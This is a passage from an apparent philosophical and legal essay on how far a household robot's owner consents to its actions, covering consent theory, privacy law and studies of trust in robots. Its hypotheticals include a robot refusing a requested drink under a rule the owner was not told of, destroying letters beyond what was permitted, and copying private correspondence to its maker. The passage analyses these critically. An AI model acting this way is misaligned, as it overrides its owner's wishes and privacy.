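On the mental account, whether the robot had permission to throw away the letters depends on what the owner had in mind when she set it to tidy. Her consent covers the letters if she meant to let it throw out whatever it classified as rubbish, but not if she meant only things that really were rubbish. She may well have had neither thought, in which case she made no exception for the letters. But nobody else can check what she was thinking, and after losing the letters she may not remember it accurately herself.

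The robot can't have more permission under the successful communication account than under the mental account, because the former only adds a condition, that someone understand what she meant. It may have much less. The maker never heard her instruction, and it is doubtful whether the robot understands anything in the relevant sense. If nobody understood her, she permitted none of the tidying, not even the removal of old newspapers. A defender could say that the maker understood at the time of sale that she would want her rooms tidied, but that would cover only the newspapers and not the letters.

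The evidential account supports the owner most clearly. The robot's cameras could pick up handwriting and string, asking her would have taken a few seconds, and the loss was permanent. The warning in the manual is evidence only that she expected some mistakes. If the maker, which has never seen her study, receives her consent, it can meet a duty to inquire only through the robot's design, for example by making the robot stop and ask about anything handwritten.

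The accounts differ more when what she communicates doesn't match what she intends. Suppose she mutters "chuck the lot", and means it, but the robot can't hear her over the vacuum cleaner. She has permitted the robot to throw everything away on the mental account, but not on the successful communication account, and probably not on Dougherty's. Ichikawa would presumably say that she consented and that any wrong lies in the failure to check. In the earlier example of the blue box, her words were clear but she had forgotten that the letters were inside. On Dougherty's account, her consent covers the letters unless the robot can see what they are and ought to ask. A defender of the mental account has to decide whether she intended to permit "emptying the box" or "throwing out what I think is in the box", which raises the problem of descriptions again.

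The maker might owe the owner something even if the robot's mistake was reasonable given its evidence. In one of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form with a patient's signature on it and says he saw the patient sign, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed. The doctor is blameless if she operates, but she wrongs the patient and owes compensation. By analogy, a maker could show that almost anyone would have mistaken the bundle for waste and still owe the owner for the letters.

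On all three accounts, the robot needs no permission to refuse to fetch the drink, so the question of scope hardly arises. It would need permission to lock the drinks cabinet or take the glass out of her hand, because that would interfere with her property or her body. Her protest would then be strong evidence that she did not permit this. The refusal might still be wrong if the maker had promised a robot that brings drinks on request. The maker would then need to show that she had released it from that promise.

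Consenting to be lifted is separate from consenting to a cracked rib. Tilton and Ichikawa quote a case from the philosopher Hallie Liberto in which a woman has sex knowing that she has a small chance of becoming pregnant. She does become pregnant, and would have refused had she known this would happen. Liberto concludes that she consented to the gamble but not to the pregnancy, and that the sex was still consensual. Similarly, an owner who asks the robot to lift her, knowing that this could hurt her, permits the lifting even if it cracks a rib. She hasn't consented to the injury, as O'Neill would insist, but it doesn't cancel her permission for the lift. Any complaint would have to be about how carefully the robot lifted her.

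That holds only if the robot lifted her in more or less the way she agreed to. Permission to lift is not permission to lift by any hold whatever. If the robot picked her up in a way that no trained carer would use, she could say that this was never the lift she agreed to. And if she lay on the floor and said nothing, the accounts divide again. On the mental account it is enough that she privately decided to let the robot lift her. On Dougherty's she must have done something to express her will, and buying the robot months earlier may be too remote, unless she bought it for this purpose. (Whether her consent may be presumed in an emergency is a further question.)

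### Being in a room and recording it

A tidying robot also takes in a great deal of information, even when it breaks nothing. In an essay describing American privacy law as it stood in 2015, Kaminski asks whether allowing a robot into a room also means allowing it to record there. Kaminski is concerned about two harms. Information from the home may end up in a setting with quite different norms, such as advertising. People may also misjudge who can observe them, because they rely on walls, trusted companions and human forgetfulness, all of which a robot can undermine.

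She picks out four features of home robots that matter to privacy law. They sense and record a great deal and often share it with third parties. They move around by themselves. They can seem like social beings, which may lead people to trust them too much. And they process information in complex and unpredictable ways.

A robot's sensing and movement could each count for or against its owner's privacy claim. A robot has to sense a room to cross it, just as a phone call has to pass through a telephone company's lines, so a court might treat the sensing as a necessary part of the service and protect what the robot senses. But everyone knows that robots can record, so a court might also infer that anyone who has one at home has agreed to recording. Similarly, a robot that opens a door and enters a room uninvited may invade its owner's privacy, but if she fully understands that it can go anywhere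 in the house, a court might decide that she took the risk that her home was no longer private. The owner who understands her robot best could therefore have the weakest claim, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that better information protects owners.

Courts have often separated permission to be somewhere from permission to gather information there. In 2013, the US Supreme Court held that police officers have an implied licence to walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may, but not to bring a drug-sniffing dog onto the porch. In a private dispute, a court found that recording a car crash victim's conversations with a nurse violated her privacy, even though she understood that the nurse would hear and remember what she said. Some decisions go the other way, such as one that found no violation when reporters posed as patients and secretly recorded at an eye doctor's office.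 Kaminski suggests that the home may make the difference, because recording there threatens privacy more than recording in public does.

These decisions fit the waiver view well, because visitors breach different norms by entering uninvited and by recording. They also suggest how the evidential account would apply to a robot. An owner who knows that her robot steers by camera has given good evidence that she permits it to look around the study, but much weaker evidence that she permits the maker to keep the pictures.

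The same agreement can have different effects depending on who wants the recordings. Under the American third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily share information with a company generally lose the constitutional protection that would require police to get a warrant for it. Kaminski thought this would probably apply to a robot's recordings if the owner had set no limits on where it went and couldn't show a belief that it wasn't recording. Kaminski also saw signs that judges were becoming uneasy about the doctrine, and in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to extend it to records of where a person's phone had been.

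Sharing information with a company can strengthen the owner's position against it, because the company may take on a duty to protect what it receives. In private disputes, courts sometimes look beyond a signed agreement to ordinary privacy norms, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a privacy policy that it considers unfair. In Manson's terms, such a policy may have very broad content but permit much less than its wording covers. Police may obtain information through someone who pretends to be a friend, but the Commission acts against companies whose designs mislead people into revealing it. Kaminski thinks that such designs could include a robot that looks more trustworthy than it is.

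Recording can itself be one of the robot's decisions when it results from emergent behaviour. Kaminski thinks emergent behaviour could affect implied consent when a robot goes beyond what its owner believes she agreed to, but she doesn't say how a court should decide. The owner's belief about what she was agreeing to would matter a great deal on the mental account, but on Dougherty's it would matter only as far as the maker had evidence of it or should have gathered some. Suppose a robot learns that it sorts paper more accurately if it first photographs every page and sends the pictures to the maker's servers for analysis. The owner agreed to let it look around her study, but she probably didn't realise she might be letting it copy her correspondence. The maker could still have pictures of every page after her letters were gone from the study.

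Some American courts have recognised a constitutional right to record, often for citizens filming the police, and companies may want to claim it for their robots' recordings. Kaminski asks how directly a company must be involved in a decision to record before it can claim that protection, and whether giving a robot the ability to decide for itself is enough. A maker that told the owner the robot had decided for itself would find it harder to argue in court that the recording was the company's own speech.

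## How much the owner must understand

Even permission to tidy can be invalid if the person giving it knows too little about what she is permitting. The owner in the running example read the whole manual and understood its warning, which is more than most buyers would do, but even a clear manual can leave out what matters most. Bioethicists distinguish between a disclosure requirement, which is what the person seeking consent must tell the other for the consent to be valid, and an understanding requirement, which is what the person giving consent must understand. They disagree about how the two are related. This disagreement matters a great deal when a maker says, perhaps truthfully, that it told the owner everything it knew.

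### The standard view

In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) describe the standard view that doctors must tell patients certain things before an operation because patients need to understand them. On this view, what the doctor must disclose is the same as what the patient must understand, and consent is invalid if either requirement is not met.

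The main codes of research ethics seem to share this view. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors in 1947, requires volunteers to have sufficient "knowledge and comprehension" of an experiment. A set of international guidelines from 2016 lists 26 items that researchers must tell volunteers about, and requires researchers to ensure that volunteers have adequately understood them. Millum and Bromwich read such codes charitably, as not requiring a volunteer to know the exact probability of every harm, but perhaps requiring a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

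The standard view has two versions, which differ over which facts a person must understand. On the interests view, she must understand every fact about the research that is relevant to her interests. On the inducements view, a version of which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defended in 1986, she must understand every fact that she would consider relevant to her decision. The two views usually require her to understand the same facts, such as a drug's serious side effects, but not always. Suppose a buyer would refuse a robot if she knew that the maker had trained it on recordings from nursing homes, though this does her no harm. She must understand that fact on the inducements view, but probably not on the interests view. If another buyer would take the robot regardless of the risk to her ribs, only the interests view requires her to understand that risk, because it affects her interests but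 not her decision.

People who take part in medical research often understand far less than either version requires. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, which Joffe and colleagues published in 2001. Of the patients surveyed, 29% agreed that the treatment in their trial had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. On the standard view, a large share of these patients did not give valid consent.

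The survey is old, but Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, a review of studies on patients' comprehension, still describe comprehension as limited. Some of this evidence may be misleading, because people forget. *All you Need is Trust?*, on genomic research in Sri Lanka, points out that valid consent depends on what participants understand at the time, not on what they remember months later. Forgetting was only part of the problem there, since some participants said they had agreed knowing that they did not fully understand the research, and others had joined with false beliefs about how they would benefit.

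Even experts who accept the standard view may hesitate to apply it. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on a list of facts people must understand before joining a biobank, which stores samples for research. About a third of potential participants still didn't understand every fact after researchers went over the information again and retested them. When the panel learned this, more than 30% of its members were unwilling to exclude people who had missed certain items. Millum and Bromwich think these experts' intuitions were better than their theory. *Informed Consent Requires Understanding* (2019) takes the stricter view that complete disclosure is not enough, and raises the question of whether researchers should set minimum thresholds for comprehension.

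### A risk that nobody knows and a risk that somebody hides

Millum and Bromwich base their argument against the standard view on two cases about a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

A researcher knows only about risks A and B of a drug. Nobody knows about risks C and D, so she is not to blame for her ignorance. She tells a volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands all of this and agrees to take the drug, and his consent seems valid.

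Now suppose the researcher also knows about C but keeps it to herself. She again tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands all this and agrees, but now his consent seems invalid.

The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, so his understanding can't explain the difference. A defender of the standard view could say that the volunteer must understand whatever the researcher ought to tell him, and that this includes C only if she knows about it. Millum and Bromwich reply that this abandons the reason for requiring understanding. If he needs to understand the risks to protect his interests, he needs to understand C just as much when nobody knows about it.

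Another defence requires the volunteer to understand only what he *could* have understood. But suppose an acquaintance of his has read an unpublished study and knows about C. The volunteer could then have learned about C, yet it would be strange if the acquaintance's reading made the volunteer's consent invalid, or if the researcher had a duty to disclose something she had no way of knowing.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* that a researcher who withholds a relevant fact gains illegitimate control over the volunteer's decision, because she chooses what he gets to consider and so partly decides for him. They call this "fraudulent disclosure", even when the researcher has no bad intention. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. They did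 not tell the patients what the cells were, because they thought the word "cancer" would cause needless anxiety. Bromwich and Millum take this worry as evidence that the patients should have heard the word, since it shows that the researchers expected the word to affect the patients' decisions.

On this account, the person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if:

1. she knows it;
2. she has reason to think it is relevant to the other person's decision; and
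3. she judges that the other person would reasonably expect her to mention it.

Such expectations explain how someone can deceive by saying nothing. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a severe headache. Patients expect doctors to mention common problems, so if a doctor doesn't mention the headache, most will assume it isn't a risk.

The understanding requirement has a different basis. Without some understanding, there is no act of consent. If a patient mishears a request to take his blood as a question about the traffic and says yes, he has not consented to the blood draw. Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She need not understand the act's risks or purpose. For example, people can lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it.

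*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains that someone knows what they are consenting to only if both people share an understanding of how the consent changes what one may do to the other. When a patient lets a nurse "draw some blood", they both understand this to mean a thin needle in the arm and a small amount of blood. A nurse who took two pints could not defend herself by saying that the patient had agreed to have blood drawn.

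Many of the cancer patients could therefore have given valid consent despite their mistakes, if the researchers had given them what Bromwich and Millum call a fair opportunity to understand. In one of their examples, Gabriel, who has taken part in half a dozen trials, stops reading the consent form after a couple of paragraphs and tells his doctor that he trusts her judgement more than his own. She is willing to explain everything, but he isn't interested. Bromwich and Millum think his consent may be valid. Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease, listens carefully but can't follow the jargon in which a researcher describes his study. Her consent would be invalid, because he had good reason to expect that she wouldn't understand him.

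Valid consent doesn't always make it right to go ahead. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. He may understand enough to give valid consent, but they think researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and this duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

### Is so little understanding enough?

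Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), agrees that disclosure and understanding have separate grounds, but thinks that Millum and Bromwich overstate the importance of control. A researcher who hands out no information sheets because she believes nobody reads them has failed her volunteers without controlling or deceiving them. Dougherty proposes that anyone who seeks consent has a duty to help the other person decide, and that consent is invalid if it results from a breach of that duty. The duty extends only to what one can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 couldn't have warned him about radiation, but a researcher who knew of the danger and gave one without warning in 2000 would have breached the duty.

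Dougherty also requires more understanding than Millum and Bromwich do. He imagines a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter and a medic who doesn't speak the refugee's language. The medic could pull the refugee out, with a 50% risk of paralysis. If they wait, engineers could do it safely, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first and killing the refugee. The medic uses gestures, which convey only the offer to move the refugee, and the refugee replies with a thumbs-up.

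The medic has explained as much as anyone could, and the refugee knows what the medic is offering to do, so the consent seems valid on Millum and Bromwich's account. Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid because the refugee knows neither the major risk nor the alternatives, and that the medic must therefore act in the refugee's best interests. A thumbs-down might still count against moving the refugee, because valid refusal requires less information than valid consent. Likewise, if an owner on the floor tells her robot not to lift her, her refusal can count even if she doesn't know how it lifts people.

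This stricter requirement still allows consent to unknown risks. Dougherty grants that someone who can't grasp what an operation's side effects are may still know roughly how likely and how bad they are, and that this can be enough for her to take responsibility for not knowing the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem for theories that base disclosure on preventing fraud. A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent and worked for similar patients. The doctor hasn't deceived anyone, so preventing fraud can't be the reason to try again. Millum and Bromwich can appeal to the duty to help people decide well, but on that account a doctor who doesn't try again may still have valid consent.

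Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, argues that medical care and medical research need different models. A fair opportunity to learn the facts may be enough for a patient receiving treatment. But if it would be wrong for a researcher to knowingly enrol a volunteer who declined that opportunity, as Gabriel did, Jansen thinks the fair opportunity view has trouble explaining why. An owner who buys a robot to help her at home resembles a patient receiving care. If the maker also uses her home to study how its robot behaves and improve the next version, she begins to resemble a research volunteer, and the stricter model becomes more appropriate.

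*Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (Taylor, 2024) discusses an example of Dougherty's that casts some doubt on the case of the risk that nobody knows. Candace asks Courtney to store a pair of antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney refuses to store anything that a dictator has owned. If Candace knows the skis were Stalin's and hides it, she deceives Courtney. If neither of them knows, Candace is blameless, but Courtney's state of mind is the same as when she is deceived. Similarly, one could argue that an innocent researcher is blameless for not mentioning risk C, but that the volunteer's consent is no better than if the researcher had hidden it. Taylor holds that ignorance can undermine consent even though it leaves a person's autonomy intact.

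Unlike Courtney, however, the volunteer knowingly took a gamble. The researcher told him that the drug might have unknown risks, whereas nobody suggested to Courtney that the skis might have an unwelcome history. This is a good reason to think that an honest warning can affect whether consent is valid, which helps the maker of a robot.

### The argument from honest ignorance

The maker can now give a better argument than "you accepted it":

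1. A person can validly consent to something with undiscovered risks if she knows that there may be some.
2. The owner knew that she was letting a robot into her home to do chores in its own way, and that she could refuse.
3. The maker told her every relevant fact it knew, and admitted that it couldn't predict everything the robot would do.
4. Her consent was therefore valid, and a surprise doesn't make it invalid afterwards.

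This argument is strong because anyone who thinks unpredictability alone defeats consent would also have to reject the first human trial of every new drug. Similarly, someone who hires a cleaner consents without being able to list the cleaner's future actions. If all three premises are true, the owner validly permitted the maker to put an unpredictable machine in her home.

An owner who accepts a robot may also have permitted its later decisions, depending on how closely a robot's unknown choice resembles a drug's unknown effect. A volunteer who takes a drug knows which act he is permitting, but a robot goes on acting for years, so its maker has to judge what the owner permitted.

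If the maker claims that the owner permitted it to supply and run the robot, the robot's decisions are like a drug's side effects, and the comparison works well. But the maker wants to show that she permitted the robot to destroy her letters, and on this claim she only risked losing them. If the maker claims instead that she permitted each decision, then the decisions are the acts she had to understand, and she couldn't have understood most of them, even on Millum and Bromwich's undemanding account. The maker would need a separate argument that a person can hand over a whole range of decisions in advance.

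A robot's maker can also do more about the robot's choices than a drug's maker can do about a drug's effects, such as liver damage. Engineers can't reliably instruct a learned control model, but they can restrict how the robot acts on its choices. For example, they could have it put everything it chooses to throw away in a box for a week. The robot would be just as unpredictable, but the owner could have retrieved her letters. If the maker could easily have added such a safeguard and didn't, it can't blame the whole loss on unpredictability.

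### What a warning of unexpected behaviour permits

The premise that the owner knew what she was permitting depends heavily on the words "may act unexpectedly". Dougherty discusses an example in which a friend asks Cameron for permission to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain that this isn't what they agreed to, because the agreement covers only the sorts of thing Cameron implicitly had in mind.

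In a harder version, the friend strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm and makes the fingers curl up, which Cameron had no idea was possible. Dougherty is tempted to say that Cameron consented to this, so he endorses only tentatively the requirement that a person must grasp the basic nature of an act. If he had rejected it, the maker would have a stronger case, but the punch would still be a problem because someone can agree to something unfamiliar without agreeing to an injury.

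An owner who reads that her robot may act unexpectedly probably imagines it stopping in the hall for no reason, folding towels oddly, or breaking a cup. It would be hard for her to complain about the towels, but the letters are much more like the punch.

Even if the maker meant the warning to cover everything, the owner may have understood it more narrowly. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a doctor who asks to insert a needle into a patient's arm for a biopsy. She means a thick biopsy needle, but he pictures an ordinary syringe and would refuse if he knew what she meant. They don't have to picture exactly the same needle, but communication succeeds only if they have the same kind in mind. If the maker means "anything at all" by "unexpectedly" and the owner takes it to mean minor oddities, the maker has successfully communicated only the minor oddities.

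The warning also fails Dougherty's test for taking on a risk whose nature one doesn't understand, because it doesn't indicate how likely or how bad the unexpected behaviour is. A warning could instead read, "Each year, in about one home in 50, the robot destroys something the owner wanted to keep, usually paper." An owner who reads this still can't predict what her robot will destroy, but she can decide whether to take the chance or lock up her letters.

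It also matters whether the owner realises how little she understands about the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that consent can remain valid when a person realises that her comprehension is poor and withholds judgement accordingly. An owner who thinks "I have no idea what this thing counts as rubbish" meets that condition. One who assumes that the robot recognises a love letter, as a human cleaner would, has a false belief that a vague warning probably won't correct. Research on robot users would be needed to establish how common such beliefs are.

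### What the maker knew, and what it could have found out

The other vulnerable premise is that the maker told the owner everything relevant. In Millum and Bromwich's second case, the researcher warns the volunteer of unknown risks, but the volunteer's consent is still invalid. A warning about unknown risks doesn't disclose the ones the maker knows about. It may even mislead the owner, who will naturally assume that the maker has already mentioned any problems it knows about.

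A maker also receives reports from many homes that an owner knows nothing about. If one home in 50 lost something irreplaceable to the robot each year, and owners reported every loss, a maker with robots in 1,500 homes would hear of about 30 losses a year. A maker who received those reports before an owner bought her robot was in the same position as the researcher who knew about risk C. Medicine has an established practice of collecting such reports, called pharmacovigilance. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* describes it as essential to a core obligation of informed consent, which is to communicate a study's risks and uncertainties and the measures for reducing them.

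The maker might say that what happened in other people's homes is confidential. Bromwich and Millum accept that privacy can justify withholding some relevant facts, as long as the person asking for consent says openly that she is withholding them. But a maker can publish a rate without naming any household. Bromwich and Millum also think a researcher has no right to sign a lucrative contract not to reveal a drug's risks, even if she then tells her volunteers about the contract. A maker would be in much the same position if it settled complaints on condition that nobody talks about them, and then told new buyers that it can't discuss past incidents.

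Withholding a fact invalidates consent only if the fact would have made a difference. If the owner had known about the other homes, she would probably still have bought the robot, but she might have put the letters in a drawer or kept the robot out of the study. So the maker's silence may invalidate her consent to the robot tidying the study, but not her consent to having the robot.

The robot's refusal to fetch the drink may have been predictable. If the maker designed the robot to be cautious about alcohol, only the owner was surprised. The maker then had a duty to tell her about this rule before selling her the robot, since people who buy a robot to fetch things would reasonably expect to be told what it won't fetch.

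A maker that didn't know about a danger may have had the chance to find out. Bromwich and Millum change their example so that risk D is well known to other specialists, but the researcher hasn't kept up with her field. They think she wrongs the volunteer by being incompetent, but his consent may still be valid, because she gains no control over him from a fact she doesn't know. However, they think a researcher does exercise illegitimate control if she is wilfully ignorant, choosing not to learn something she has reason to think the volunteer would find relevant.

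Without that exception, a maker could shorten its list of warnings by testing less. If a maker avoids testing its robot's grip on models of elderly ribs because the results might frighten buyers, it can't use its ignorance as an excuse when the robot cracks someone's rib. It is harder to judge a maker that never thought to test what its robot does with old letters. The owner's consent may still be valid on Bromwich and Millum's account, but it probably isn't on Dougherty's, since the duty to disclose includes what the maker can reasonably be expected to know.

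Dougherty's answer seems better for robots. The maker is usually the only party able to run the tests, and an owner who reads that some behaviour is unpredictable will assume that somebody has tried to predict it. No maker can test every object in every house, so it should choose tests by how common the situation is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much the test costs. Family letters are common and irreplaceable, and an engineer could hide 50 bundles of them in piles of waste paper in an afternoon. It is much less reasonable to expect a maker to foresee a harm caused only by an odd combination of a robot's goals and one particular house.

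### What a maker must disclose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors must tell patients. The professional standard requires them to mention whatever doctors in their field conventionally mention. Makers of household robots have hardly had time to form such a convention, and one formed now might consist of vague warnings. The reasonable person standard requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant. For a robot, that surely includes the injuries and losses it is known to cause, roughly how often they happen, any requests it will refuse, and when a person may be controlling it. Dougherty's stricter requirement adds the main alternatives, such as a human carer or a robot that can't lift people.

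The individual standard goes further and requires doctors to disclose what this particular patient would find relevant. A maker that sells thousands of robots online can't know that one buyer keeps her parents' letters in a pile on the floor. It could adapt a procedure that Millum and Bromwich suggest, in which the person seeking consent first gives the facts that people can generally be expected to find relevant, then asks whether the other person wants to know more. During setup, the robot could ask the owner whether the house contains anything she couldn't replace. The maker would learn from her answer which of the robot's known mistakes she most needed to hear about.

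Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a disclosure was adequate. In *Informed Consent and Standard of Care*, Macklin and Shepherd defend the American regulators who found serious flaws in the consent forms for SUPPORT, a government-sponsored clinical trial, and argue that the forms left out foreseeable risks. Others defended the forms in several articles. The two sides disagreed even about how to describe risks and benefits. Robot makers and owners will probably have similar arguments, with less precedent to guide them.

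More disclosure isn't always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a form listing every very serious risk can be so long that it prevents people from understanding it. Millum and Bromwich add that many research consent forms look like the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading, and so give the false impression that nobody expects them to be read. The warning about letters could easily end up deep in a robot's manual, where an owner might miss it. American research rules now require consent forms to start with a short summary of the facts most likely to help someone decide. A maker could do the same on the first screen a buyer sees.

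A maker may also owe disclosures to people other than the owner. Dougherty argues that some duties of disclosure exist for the sake of transparency, and that breaching them doesn't invalidate anyone's consent. In his example, a politician conceals a campaign donation, and a neighbour who would have objected to the donor invites the politician to dinner. The politician has wronged the public but isn't trespassing in the neighbour's house. A maker might have a duty to publish its accident records so that regulators and journalists can hold it to account. If it didn't publish them but told buyers about the accidents relevant to their decisions, their consent could still be valid.

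## What people understand about robots and how robots sway them

Even when a maker tells an owner everything that matters about her robot, her consent may be doubtful for two reasons. She may not have understood what the robot can and can't do. Or she may understand this, but the robot's presence and speech may influence her so strongly that her knowledge makes little difference to what she agrees to.

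### What people know about their robots

Few people have lived with an autonomous humanoid, so most of the evidence comes from people who judged a robot on video or met one briefly. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed real test results to 112 non-roboticists recruited online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 kitchen tasks for a robot arm, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. Before a task, the participant might see an estimate of how often the robot would succeed, its most likely failure, the same facts about a similar task, or nothing. The participant then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, with successes shown in proportion to its real success rate.

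Participants were more comfortable having the robot do the task at home when its success rate was higher. Descriptions of failures didn't make them more comfortable, but most participants found the descriptions useful. A maker that wants to reassure buyers therefore has a reason to publish success rates and leave out failures, although buyers want to know about both.

Participants were much worse at predicting what the robot would do. When they had seen an estimated success rate, they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would probably have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers inferred each prediction from the participant's confidence and counted a neutral answer as predicting failure. When participants reported the highest confidence in the robot, the estimated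 success rate averaged only about 76%.

Sheidlower and colleagues also had 14 people watch a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. People standing next to it worried more about their own homes. One wanted to know if a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another imagined a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

Owners could also ask the robot questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer* (2025) collected questions that people would want to ask a household robot, including how it made a decision, what might go wrong and who can control it. One was "What tasks do you believe are part of cleaning the room?" An owner who asked this before her robot tidied the study might have learned what it does with old paper, if its answer matched its behaviour. In *Who Owns The Robot* (2025), people consulted about robots for mental wellbeing also wanted a robot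 that could answer questions about its abilities, because they thought a humanlike appearance could create unrealistic expectations.

People can misread even signals designed to inform them. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a street robot that sometimes needed help, researchers interviewed 21 passers-by who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed anything. Two people took its waving flag for a greeting, and three thought its beep was a warning not to bump into it.

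Some people may be willing to trust a robot without understanding it. For *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly*, Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps surveyed 102 people in 2017 about an imaginary robot that delivers medicine. Four of the 12 elderly respondents would trust it without knowing how it made decisions, compared with 16% of those under 50. Yet ten of the 12 also wanted to be able to change how it decided. Twelve people are far too few to show how elderly people in general feel. Poulsen and colleagues suspect that some elderly people are desperate enough for care to accept whatever is on offer. If they are right, better information would not solve the problem, because these people would still have no good alternative to the robot.

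### Terms that people accept without reading

Robot makers put many of their warnings in writing, but people rarely read what they accept online. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. To join more quickly, 74% skipped the privacy policy. The average reading time was 73 seconds, for a text that would take an adult about half an hour. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed that clause.

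Shoppers also ignore the terms when they are spending money outside experiments. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Someone about to spend $20,000 on a robot may well read more than students joining a free website, who have little reason to be careful.

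Ignoring the terms can be a sensible choice. *Knowledge Isn't Power* discusses "contracts of adhesion", which a customer can accept or reject but not negotiate. A buyer who spends an evening reading one learns what she is giving up, but another maker's terms may be much the same.

A buyer who doesn't read the terms may still give valid consent if she had a fair opportunity to understand, which Bromwich and Millum require. But if a maker knows that almost nobody opens its terms and puts its only warning about lost papers there, it has hardly given buyers that opportunity.

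### When knowing better may not help

A short, clear warning on the first screen would solve much of this problem. But James Berzuk, a computer scientist at the University of Manitoba, and colleagues in computing and law argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that even a well-informed person may be unable to consent properly to a social robot. Social robots are designed to communicate through humanlike or animal-like behaviour. A humanoid that does chores and talks to its owner has some of these features, even if its maker doesn't call it a social robot.

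Their argument starts from the gap between what such a robot displays and what happens inside it. It may smile without feeling friendly, and its eyes may follow a person only because its software tracks faces. People respond to such displays partly by instinct. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute feelings to moving geometric shapes and even a moving stick. A robot in the room tends to affect people more than a character on a screen does. Berzuk and colleagues argue that these responses may persist after people learn how the robot works, much as people grow attached to film characters they know to be fictional. If so, explaining a robot to its owner may not change how she reacts when it speaks to her.

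The comparison with films also suggests a reply, because people who cry over a character's death don't call an ambulance. A feeling can persist after an explanation without controlling what people do. To show a problem for consent, Berzuk and colleagues need evidence that robots change people's *decisions* despite what those people know.

In one experiment, researchers gave people a tedious task and told them they could quit at any time. Whenever someone tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some of those who obeyed said they did so because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything new. They had given up arguing with it, as one might with an automated telephone menu, and weren't treating it as a person whose feelings mattered.

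### Following a faulty robot

The best-known experiments on this question are about ten years old and used robots much simpler than today's. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes one in a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for research. Forty people, aged 19 to 60, came one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot worked properly for some participants, while for others it carried out their selections incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way.

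The robot then made some odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, using a password the robot supplied for the friend's account. Most people did what it asked. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot* (2015), the main report of the experiment, reports that people who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and trustworthy, but its faults made no substantial difference to whether they complied.

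When asked to explain themselves, 26 of the 40 gave answers that Salem and colleagues classified as "autopilot", such as saying they thought a request was odd but followed it without question. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned the experiment, but more may have complied because of it, since nobody asked about this directly. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. Others mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which many people obeyed a scientist's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Participants still used some judgment, since they complied more readily with some requests than with others, depending on factors such as whether the effects could be undone.

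This experiment raises a problem with having robots ask before they throw things away. The owner in the running example could have saved her letters if her robot had asked before throwing away anything handwritten. In Hertfordshire, though, the robot did ask, and people threw the letters away themselves. Those letters belonged to someone else, and an owner would surely look harder at a bundle from her own mother. But she might still say yes without looking if the robot asked "Shall I clear this pile?" for the twentieth time that week.

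People also followed an unreliable robot in what seemed to be an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and had a robot controlled by a hidden researcher lead them to a conference room. Sometimes it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it guide them badly.

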